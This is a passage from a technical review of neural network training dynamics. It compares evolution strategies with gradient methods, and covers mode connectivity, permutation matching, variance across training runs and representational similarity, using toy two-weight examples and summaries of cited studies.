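Both runs began from the same model, which pretraining had already placed in a broad region where large random changes do little harm. When Hoy and colleagues moved this model in random directions, its accuracy on other tasks fell about as slowly as it did along the ES update. Moving along the line from the ES model to the GRPO model mainly removes the ES drift bit by bit, and a model that tolerates all of the drift will probably tolerate part of it. The absence of a barrier therefore mainly shows how broad the region around the pretrained model is. It is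 not evidence that ES and gradient descent would find the same basin independently.

The test also measured accuracy, which depends only on whether the model's final answer is correct. The probability of the right answer could fall substantially along the line without changing the model's answer, creating a barrier in the loss but not in accuracy. The experiments were also small, with three random seeds for the Qwen model and one for a Llama model.

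Comparing two ES runs would help to interpret the distances. By the drift formula, two runs with different random perturbations should end about 123 apart after 100 steps, because their drifts are independent. Each would be about 87 from the GRPO model, so an ES model would be closer in weight space to the GRPO model than to another ES model. Most of the gap between the methods therefore comes from randomness between runs and would exist even if both had learned the same thing.

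### Forgetting

Drift that does not affect the task being trained can still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on Countdown and tested it throughout on HellaSwag, a benchmark for choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. ES nearly reached its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. By step 500, the ES model had moved about a thousand times as far from the original model as the GRPO model had.

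The drift formula explains why the damage continues after learning stops. Once no perturbation improves the reward, the guided movement ends, but the random movement continues at the same rate. The formula also shows that the ratio of the two methods' distances depends on how long training runs, because the ES distance keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps.

Qiu and colleagues had reported the opposite, that ES changed a model's outputs less than GRPO did when they trained it to be concise. Hoy and colleagues' results suggest how both findings could be correct. They used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far training shifted the model's output probabilities. After Countdown training, the median shift on Countdown itself was 0.20 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding. On chemistry questions, which neither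 method had trained on yet, it was 0.14 for ES and 0.01 for GRPO. ES can therefore change a model less on the task it is being trained on and more on other tasks. But the shifts vary a lot between seeds. In one GRPO run, chemistry training shifted the model's answers on BoolQ by 4.4, more than ES shifted them on any untrained task.

The harm from drift also depended on how long training lasted. The original Qwen3 model scored 77.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 77.0% after 100 steps of ES on Countdown, the same as after GRPO. After training on all four tasks, the ES model scored 73.8% and the GRPO model scored 78.3%. As the model learned the other three tasks, its accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% to 64.9% under ES but stayed near 70% under GRPO. The contrast was sharper on the Llama model, where ES training on the later tasks cut Countdown accuracy from 37.4% to 20.3%, while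 GRPO raised it slightly.

ES also had some beneficial side effects. The Qwen model followed instructions slightly better after ES training than before, and slightly worse after GRPO. Its chemistry accuracy rose from about 64% to 69% while ES trained it on Countdown and mathematics, but hardly changed under GRPO.

According to the formula, it should be possible to reduce drift without limiting learning. Halving α and doubling T halves the squared drift but leaves αT, the maximum guided distance, unchanged. Doubling N also halves the squared drift. Either change doubles the computation. Abdi et al. and Hoy et al. used 30 copies throughout, so their results do not test whether a larger population would prevent forgetting.

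### One image, two kinds of network

The language models of Hoy and colleagues differed slightly in their answers, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce almost exactly the same output for every input. Each network draws one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning that point's colour. Running the network on every point produces the whole image. The activity of each hidden unit can also be displayed as an image to show how the network builds the picture.

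The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images generated by networks. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new generation made by mutating and recombining the parents' networks. Anyone could publish an image for others to continue from. The algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks and adds units and connections over the generations. Nobody set a target, but visitors found thousands of recognisable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

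Kumar and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce these three images by gradient descent. With the skull network's original architecture, training got stuck in local minima from all three random starts. They therefore rewrote each evolved network as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps on all the pixels at once. The trained networks reproduced the images almost perfectly.

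The hidden units of the gradient-trained networks look very different from those of the evolved networks. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation like this fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network represents one concept in several disconnected pieces, for example by computing the two halves of a symmetric skull separately. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other, for example if a change to the apple's stem also changes its body. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

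Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time to see how the image changed. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the gradient-trained skull network mostly distorts the image in ways that have no clear meaning. For the skull comparison, they chose examples that showed each network at its best, and they published the complete set.

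Even two-weight networks that compute the same function can respond differently to such changes. At (1, 1), adding 0.1 to either weight changes the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 1.1. At (10, 0.1), adding 0.1 to the first weight gives 1.01, and adding it to the second gives 2. Because training works by changing weights, two networks that currently agree on every input may learn different things from further training.

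Kumar and colleagues checked two objections. The irregular patterns also appeared in networks with only ReLU units, so the unusual mixture of activation functions in the Picbreeder networks does not explain them. The patterns also remained when the researchers looked at combinations of units instead of single ones, which makes it less likely that the choice of coordinates was hiding a tidy representation. The evidence is still largely visual and comes from three images that the researchers picked as notable examples.

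### What else differed in the Picbreeder comparison

The experiment does not isolate the effect of evolution, because the evolved and gradient-trained networks differed in several other ways. People chose the parents, and people tend to like symmetry. A visitor who kept selecting symmetric images was also unknowingly selecting networks in which symmetry survives mutation. The Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, so later units could reuse patterns that earlier ones computed, whereas gradient descent had to organise a large, densely connected network with random weights all at once.

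Only the gradient-trained networks had a fixed target. This was the Picbreeder skull, which an evolved network had already produced, so the image was bound to suit that network's structure. A fairer test would also use evolution to reproduce images that it had not discovered.

Kumar and colleagues report that in 2011 Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human choices along the way. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Extra size is only indirect evidence of a fractured representation, but it suggests that searching without a target mattered more than using evolution instead of gradients. Kumar and colleagues also expect fractured representations to arise in evolutionary algorithms, especially those that optimise for a single fixed objective, and say the problem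 is "almost certainly not exclusive to SGD".

They also stress the order in which features appeared. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like skulls, and they acquired a rough face before the details. If this order caused the tidy structure, the representation is path dependent even though the picture is not. Training a network by gradient descent on the same series of ancestral images would test this directly, since a network that learned symmetry first might keep it.

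Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also have fractured representations. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which GPT-4 gets right. Such errors are compatible with a fractured representation but do not reveal the model's internal structure. There is also no evolved language model for comparison.

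### Follow-up studies

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with a model that can judge images, and examined one skull network that evolved this way. Changing the network's weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the altered images still looked like skulls. Its representation was much less fractured than that of Kumar and colleagues' gradient-trained skull, but it did not separate neatly into features such as the eyes and mouth. This suggests that some of the effect does not require direct human selection, although the model's choices may reflect human tastes because it was trained on human images and text. The paper notes that the evolved network, unlike the gradient-trained one, had also evolved its architecture, and that the two skulls were different images.

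Architecture may also explain part of the difference. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find compositional solutions, which build an image from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity. If so, gradient descent does not always produce fractured networks, and it may be unlikely to find compositional solutions in a dense architecture designed to hold an evolved solution.

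*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast in the butterfly, where the gradient-trained network's hidden patterns are asymmetric and full of fine, irregular detail. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares pairs of networks that have identical outputs but different kinds of representation, and concludes that the unified kind protects against forgetting during later learning. Both studies build on the original Picbreeder networks, so they do not independently confirm that evolution produces such representations.

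### Comparisons from random starting weights

Pretraining determined the region of weight space in the language-model experiments, so the clearest evidence about training from scratch is still the work of Zhang and colleagues and of Whitelam and colleagues on small networks. Those experiments compared learning curves and weights, but did not test for loss barriers between individual evolved and gradient-trained networks.

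A direct test would train many networks of one architecture from random weights with each method, then measure the loss along paths between pairs of trained networks. It would need ES–ES and SGD–SGD pairs as well as mixed ones, because a barrier between an evolved network and a gradient-trained one could result from their different random starts. If the barriers between mixed pairs were no higher than those between networks trained by the same method, the test would provide no evidence that the methods tend to reach different basins.

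## Repeated training runs: early divergence and connected minima

Two gradient descent runs from different random starts usually end with similar accuracy, but the loss along the straight line between their final weights often rises far above its value at either end. If the runs share an early part of training, there is often no such rise, even when they see the remaining data in different orders.

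### Barriers on the straight line

For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the barrier is the largest value of

L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂)]

as λ goes from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss of a blend of the two networks. The bracket is the loss the blend would have if the loss changed at a constant rate from one end of the line to the other. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the error rate instead of the loss and subtract the average of the two ends. If the quantity rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 along the line, the formula above gives a barrier of zero and their version gives 0.1. Two networks with no appreciable barrier between them have linear mode connectivity.

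In the two-weight network, blending two minima (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) gives the output

1 + λ(1 − λ)(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − 2)

The output rises to 1.62 at the midpoint between (2.06, 0.49) and (0.49, 2.06), so the barrier is 0.19. It falls to zero at the midpoint between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which is the saddle point, so the barrier there is 0.5. All four networks compute the same function. Flipping both signs of (−1, −1) turns it into (1, 1) and removes the barrier. Exchanging a with b in one network of the first pair turns it into the other and removes that barrier too.

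### Curved paths of low loss

Two minima with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path. The curve ab = 1 joins (2.06, 0.49) to (0.49, 2.06) at zero loss, but (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on separate branches of it. A second hidden unit makes it possible to connect them. The output is then a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which stays at 1 if (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) both equal (cos φ, sin φ). Turning φ from 0 to 180 degrees changes a₁ and b₁ from 1 to −1 at zero loss, although the barrier on the straight line is still 0.5.

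In 2018, two groups found such paths between independently trained image classifiers. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) connected networks by simple curves, including chains of straight segments, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. In the two-weight network, adding one bend at (1, 1) to the straight path from (2.06, 0.49) to (0.49, 2.06) lowers the highest loss along the path from 0.19 to about 0.009.

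*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) looked for a low-loss path between two trained networks by starting from the straight line between them. The method places several intermediate networks along the line and moves them towards lower loss as if springs connected them, adding more wherever the loss between neighbours is still too high. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later showed that such paths belong to low-loss regions with several dimensions, which connect many trained networks at once.

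Nearly all of this evidence came from classifiers until Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, tested a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and a model that learns to match images with captions. For each kind of model, they trained two networks from different random starts, then moved one towards the other a few layers at a time, retraining it briefly after each move to bring the loss back down. This produced a low-loss path between the two networks in both cases. But they tested one pair of each kind, so the result shows only that such paths can exist. The paths are also curved, so the two networks need not share a basin.

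### Splitting one run into two

Frankle and colleagues asked how early a run settles into a basin. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two copies' weights. If the error rose by less than two percentage points, they called the network stable at step k.

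Only the smallest network, trained on handwritten digits, was stable from the start. For the others, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing when k was zero, even though both copies had started from identical weights. The networks became stable later in training:

| Network | Dataset | Stable after this share of training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
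| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These are all convolutional networks, and ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs than CIFAR-10. The figures are for test error. Measured on the training images, Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result on its own. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run from step k, with the learning rate reset to its initial schedule. The barriers barely changed, so the result depends on the state of the network when the runs split.

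This is close to the test for path dependence described earlier, with the first k steps as the history. Once a network is stable, runs that share a history end in the same basin, while runs with different histories usually end in basins separated by barriers. The basin is therefore path dependent, at least before accounting for symmetries.

### Renumbering the hidden units

Some barriers may exist only because the same hidden units appear in a different order in two networks. Suppose a network with two hidden units has to copy two inputs to two outputs. In one solution, unit 1 carries the first input and unit 2 carries the second, while in another the roles are swapped. If we average the weights of the two networks, each unit receives half of each input and passes half of its activity to each output. The input (1, 0) then produces (½, ½) instead of (1, 0). Swapping the units in one network,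 along with their weights, makes the two networks identical.

A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such renumberings, or permutations. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that permutations account for the barriers between most SGD solutions (cited in Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, *Git Re-Basin*, 2022). If they are right, then for almost any two trained networks, renumbering the units of one can put both in the same basin.

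*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a weaker statement for linear networks with invertible weight matrices. If the hidden layers have at least two units, any two minima can be joined by a zero-loss path, which may be curved, after a suitable permutation of the hidden units. The two-weight network needs a change of sign instead because it has only one hidden unit and so nothing to permute.

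Entezari and colleagues supported their conjecture by showing that barriers between independent runs look like barriers between randomly renumbered copies of one network. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this would also be true if there were several kinds of solution that differed by more than renumbering, all with similar barriers between them. A better test is to find the permutation that aligns two runs and see whether the barrier between them disappears.

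Trying every permutation is impossible, so Ainsworth and colleagues look for the one that brings the weights of network B as close as possible to those of network A. Finding the best permutation for all layers together is also too hard in general, but matching the units of one layer while the others stay fixed is a standard assignment problem, like giving each of 512 workers a different job. Computers solve it quickly. The algorithm goes through the layers in random order, improving one at a time, and stops when nothing changes. It takes about three seconds for the network with three layers of 512 units and uses no training data.

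The algorithm removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. It also removed the barrier between ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but only when they were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, the largest reduction in the barrier that Ainsworth and colleagues report is 67%, for ResNet-50. They also list cases in which matching fails, including narrow networks, networks early in training, some networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate, and ConvNeXt, an architecture with few permutation symmetries.

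A failed search does not refute the conjecture, because the algorithm may have missed a suitable permutation. For example, Ainsworth and colleagues could not find good permutations early in training, but they cite work by Benzing and colleagues in which permutations found at the end of training also removed the barrier at the beginning. The conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for wide networks because there are too many permutations to check.

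Some solutions cannot be matched by permutation, though. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks by hand that decide whether a point has a negative first coordinate and a positive second one. One network tests the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, and the other does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, but none of the four possible permutations removes the barrier between them. So if SGD solutions can usually be matched, SGD's implicit bias must be part of the reason, not just the architecture.

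Success with pairs also does not show that larger groups of networks can share one basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that each pair may need its own permutation, whereas a shared basin requires a single permutation of each network that works with all the others at once. The paper gives only preliminary evidence that this is possible, finding that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) describes a related problem with one method of merging many networks, which matches each network to the average of the others even though that average may not lie in any basin. The paper instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

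### Changing a single weight

Frankle and colleagues changed the whole sequence of batches after the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked how small a difference is enough. Their procedure removes all other randomness:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step t.
2. Make two copies and add a small perturbation to the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, in the same order, with the same alterations to the images.
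4. Measure the barrier between them, with and without matching the hidden units.

At the start of training, perturbing a single weight of a ResNet-20 was enough to produce a large barrier on CIFAR-10. Perturbations at 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights also did so reliably. The same perturbations had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the initial scale, caused a barrier.

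Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights either along the gradient for one batch or in a random direction. Networks tolerated random perturbations better, but at initialisation both kinds led to large barriers. Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate all improved stability. Combining a wide, shallow network with a slower increase still did not remove the barriers caused by perturbations at the start of training.

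Matching the hidden units did not reduce these barriers. Both copies started with almost identical weights, so there was little reason for their units to end up in a different order. The hidden representations also differed more when the barriers were higher. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might still find a permutation that theirs missed.

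The two-weight network has a similar sensitive period if it starts near the line that leads into the saddle. The starts (1, −0.99) and (1, −1.01) lead to different branches, with a barrier of 0.5 between the endpoints. About five units of time into the first run, when the output has reached 0.5, a change of the same size moves the endpoint by only about 0.01. The analogy is incomplete because the gap between the runs grows exponentially near the saddle, whereas Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier between their networks grew exponentially during training.

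Pretrained networks are far more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 tolerated much larger perturbations than a network with random weights. This fits with the lack of a barrier between the ES and GRPO language models, which started from the same pretrained model.

More pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks that require judging whether one text answers or implies another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. With more pretraining, OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable in some cases when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining fits a network so closely to its original data that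 the network becomes fragile, but they have not tested this.

### Wide networks without renumbering

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can be averaged successfully without matching. This casts doubt on the idea that matching works in wide networks because they have more permutations to choose from. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a midpoint blend loses compared with the original networks.

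| Network | Width | Dataset | Loss of accuracy without matching | Loss of accuracy with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16 times normal | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | 16 times normal | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | 16 times normal | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 32 times normal | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

These averages show that, at these widths, a blend can be fairly accurate without matching. They come from only three pairs of networks and vary a lot, so they do not establish that matching is harmful.

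The loss itself still had a barrier until Ito and colleagues rescaled the outputs of the blended networks. Blending can shrink a network's outputs, as a two-layer example shows. Let the output again be a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and suppose one solution uses only the first hidden unit (a₁ = b₁ = 1) and the other only the second (a₂ = b₂ = 1). In their average, all four weights are ½, so the output is ½ instead of 1. Doubling the output corrects this. A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so shrinking all its outputs by the same factor makes it less confident but does not change its answers.

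Ito and colleagues find roughly the same pattern in wide networks with many layers. After ℓ layers, the activity of the averaged network is close to (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two networks' activities. It therefore gives nearly the same answers as an ensemble that runs both networks and averages their outputs. This depends on low-rank weight matrices, which let the two solutions coexist without much interference. When Ito and colleagues weakened the penalty on large weights, the rank rose and the averaged networks stopped working.

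These networks may have found different solutions. In the two-layer example, the average works because the solutions use different hidden units. When an average works, the two networks may therefore be nearly the same after matching, or different enough not to interfere with each other.

### Why training may not follow a low-loss path

If low-loss paths connect so many solutions, one might expect noisy training to wander along them from one solution to another. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, argue that changes in curvature prevent this. Consider the loss

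L(x, y) = ½ g(y)x²

where g(y) is always positive. The loss is zero everywhere on the line x = 0, so nothing prevents gradient descent from staying at any y. Noise makes x fluctuate around zero, with a variance of T/g(y), where the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. The slope of the loss in the y direction is ½g′(y)x², so the average force on y is

−½T g′(y)/g(y)

The fluctuations therefore push y towards places where the valley is less steep, as if the loss had an extra term, (T/2) ln g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues call a rise in this term an entropic barrier, which disappears when there is no noise. (They print the term as T ln g(y), but their equations give half that.)

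On the curve ab = 1, the curvature across the valley is about fifty times as high at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), which makes the effective loss about 2T higher at (10, 0.1). If the noise were equally strong in every direction, a long run would be about seven times as likely to be near (1, 1) as in an equally long stretch of the curve near (10, 0.1). Between (2.06, 0.49) and (0.49, 2.06), however, the flattest point is (1, 1), in the middle of the path, so the noise would pull both runs towards it.

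Di Carlo and colleagues trained neural networks to classify CIFAR-10 images and used Draxler and colleagues' method to find low-loss paths between the trained networks. The loss inside a path was often lower than at its ends, but the curvature was much higher. They then started networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, projecting each step back onto the path. The networks returned to an endpoint, even when this meant a slight increase in loss. They returned faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which make the noise stronger.

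This is good evidence for a force along the path, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, because without the projection the networks left the path in other directions. Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the splitting experiment and found that entropic barriers persisted after the loss barriers had gone. Two copies may therefore be unlikely to reach each other's position even when there is no loss barrier between them.

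### Training on different data

The splitting experiments use the same dataset for both copies. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained each copy on different data and kept the other sources of randomness the same. In one experiment, they trained each copy on half of the training images, with the same mixture of classes in each half. In others, the class mixtures differed, or they trained the copies on satellite images taken at different wavelengths.

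Even with the same mixture of classes, every network except the one with a single hidden layer developed barriers at small batch sizes. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced the effect of the data but did not always remove it. Hepburn and colleagues regard the difference in data as another source of gradient noise, which would explain why the same settings help in both cases.

They also found that distance in weight space predicts barriers poorly. Some fully connected networks had nearly perpendicular weights and no barrier between them, while some deep convolutional networks had very similar weights and a clear barrier. Networks in the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks in different basins. An ensemble therefore gains more from networks in different basins, because their errors are more likely to cancel.

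### What follows from a zero barrier

A zero barrier means that blending two networks does not raise the loss above the interpolated loss of the originals, on the data used for the test. The two networks can still make different predictions. In the earlier linear regression example, every blend of the solutions (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) fits the training data, but the two solutions give different predictions for a new input. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them had different representations.

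Low barriers between neighbouring networks also do not guarantee a low barrier between more distant ones. In the two-weight network, the barriers from (1, 1) to (2.06, 0.49) and to (0.49, 2.06) are both about 0.009, but the barrier between (2.06, 0.49) and (0.49, 2.06) is 0.19. If barriers up to 0.01 counted as negligible, (1, 1) would share a basin with each of the other two networks, but those two would not share a basin with each other.

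How large a barrier appears can also depend on whether it is measured in loss or accuracy. Hepburn and colleagues report cases in which the loss barrier was only between 0.1 and 1 but accuracy fell by up to 15%, while Ito and colleagues found a loss barrier where accuracy hardly fell.

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that two networks that cannot be linearly connected must use different mechanisms. A barrier between two networks can be evidence of such a difference, but only after the networks have been matched to allow for symmetries. For example, the networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a barrier of 0.5 but differ only in the sign of their hidden unit.

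### Variation in test accuracy

Runs that end in different basins can still be almost equally accurate. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different random seeds. After 64 passes through the training data, their average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

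To find out whether the high-scoring runs had produced better networks, Jordan divided the test images into two halves. Networks that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Repeating the training many times and keeping the best network would therefore have brought almost no improvement.

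The reason is that the networks make nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of them classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If these results were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If each image were a separate coin flip with its own odds, test accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance would be about 20 times smaller on an unlimited supply of similar images, giving a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

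Jordan explains the size of the variation by another regularity, that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. With two classes, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the networks get an image wrong with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of each coin flip is p(1 − p), half as much. With an average error rate of e and n test images, the accuracy therefore has a variance of about

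e/(2n)

For an error rate of 5.6% and 10,000 images, the predicted standard deviation is 0.17 percentage points. This is close to the measured value, even though CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

Mutlu's experiment with digits learned in opposite orders did not include a comparison with ordinary runs. Given this regularity, two runs of similar accuracy that differ only in their seeds would probably also disagree on about 3% of the test images, so Mutlu's figure is not evidence that the order mattered more than chance.

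Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether the random starting weights or the order of the data causes more variation. Jordan cites a possible explanation from Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement as changing everything. Jordan reproduced this result, although it depended on how long training lasted. If any early difference is enough to separate two runs completely, it makes little sense to divide the variation between sources.

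The variation is sometimes harmful. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 that independent errors would give, so some of these networks were probably better than others. Jordan also found real differences in quality between fine-tuning runs of the large version of BERT, but little difference between runs of the smaller version. Runs also differed substantially when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images.

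## Whether representations and mechanisms recur across runs

Training runs that score almost equally well on ordinary test data can differ widely on inputs unlike the training data. They can also differ in their internal representations and in the steps they use to reach the same answer.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

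Every BERT run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from MNLI. Two runs disagreed on about 7% of the labels, on average, although each got about 16% wrong. Jordan's independently trained image classifiers disagreed about as often as each was wrong, so the BERT runs shared a larger proportion of their mistakes than those classifiers did.

The runs differed much more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A model that answers "implies" whenever two sentences contain the same words will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and most of the variation came from the sixth, in which the sentences share words but the first does not imply the second.

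This range is far too wide to come from the choice of test examples. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another sentence-pair task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.80 percentage points, most of it due to the choice of test examples.

McCoy and colleagues used the same pretrained weights in every run, so their result does not show how different pretraining would affect the outcome. Some architectures are more consistent across runs than others. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained six types of network 100 times each on data that fitted two different rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others learned one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest.

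In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. More test data from that distribution does not help to choose between them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly concludes that minimising the training error does not guarantee good behaviour on a different distribution.

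### Basins and generalisation strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues fall into two groups, with low barriers between models in the same group and high barriers between models in different groups. The smaller group relies on which words the sentences share, whatever their order. The larger group takes account of syntax but tends to treat a sentence as implying any clause it contains. Models that detect duplicate questions or classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical also form groups that generalise differently.

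The loss barriers predicted how a model would behave on HANS, even though they were measured on ordinary validation data. The sharpness of the minimum was a much worse predictor. Juneja and colleagues also tracked models as they were fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions. Some shortcut-using models near the boundary between the groups moved towards the better-generalising group, but models near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. A model's final strategy may therefore be predictable early in fine-tuning.

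However, the basin a model is in does not fully determine how it generalises. Blends of two word-overlap models had a lower loss on HANS than either original, so their basin contains networks that generalise better than the ones SGD found. The two groups also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary data, so the barriers may partly reflect that difference.

Longer pretraining might make fine-tuning more consistent, but the amount of pretraining alone does not reliably predict consistency. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that Juneja and colleagues found no such separation between fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained for much longer on more data. The post suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out, so every run uses it. By this reasoning, fine-tuning would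 be path dependent in very large language models, because their pretraining stops far from convergence. On two tasks, however, Kwok and colleagues found the largest barriers in the version of BERT with the most pretraining.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data for different purposes. The paper compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are partial records of one underlying world. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained only on images and one trained only on text should increasingly represent the same things as similar.

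Two networks may have different numbers of hidden units, so researchers usually compare how each one arranges the same set of inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model images and the language model the captions of those images.

For each of the m inputs, neighbour overlap compares the lists of the k closest inputs in the two networks. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated representations score about k/(m − 1).

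Centred kernel alignment (CKA) depends on the distances between all the inputs. For each network, subtract the average activity from the activity produced by each input, then make a table of the dot products between every two inputs. If A and B are the tables for the two networks,

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

with each sum taken over all i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it does not change if one representation is rotated or uniformly enlarged.

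The hidden activity of the two-weight network is its input multiplied by a, so the hidden activities for the solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) differ only in scale and score 1 on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Networks with two hidden units can compute the same function and still score less than 1. Suppose three inputs produce the hidden activities (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) in one network. In a second network, the first unit has twice the activity and half the outgoing weight, so the output is the same. The nearest neighbour of the first input is now the third input instead of the second, which gives a neighbour overlap of 0.67 with k = 1. The CKA is 0.88.

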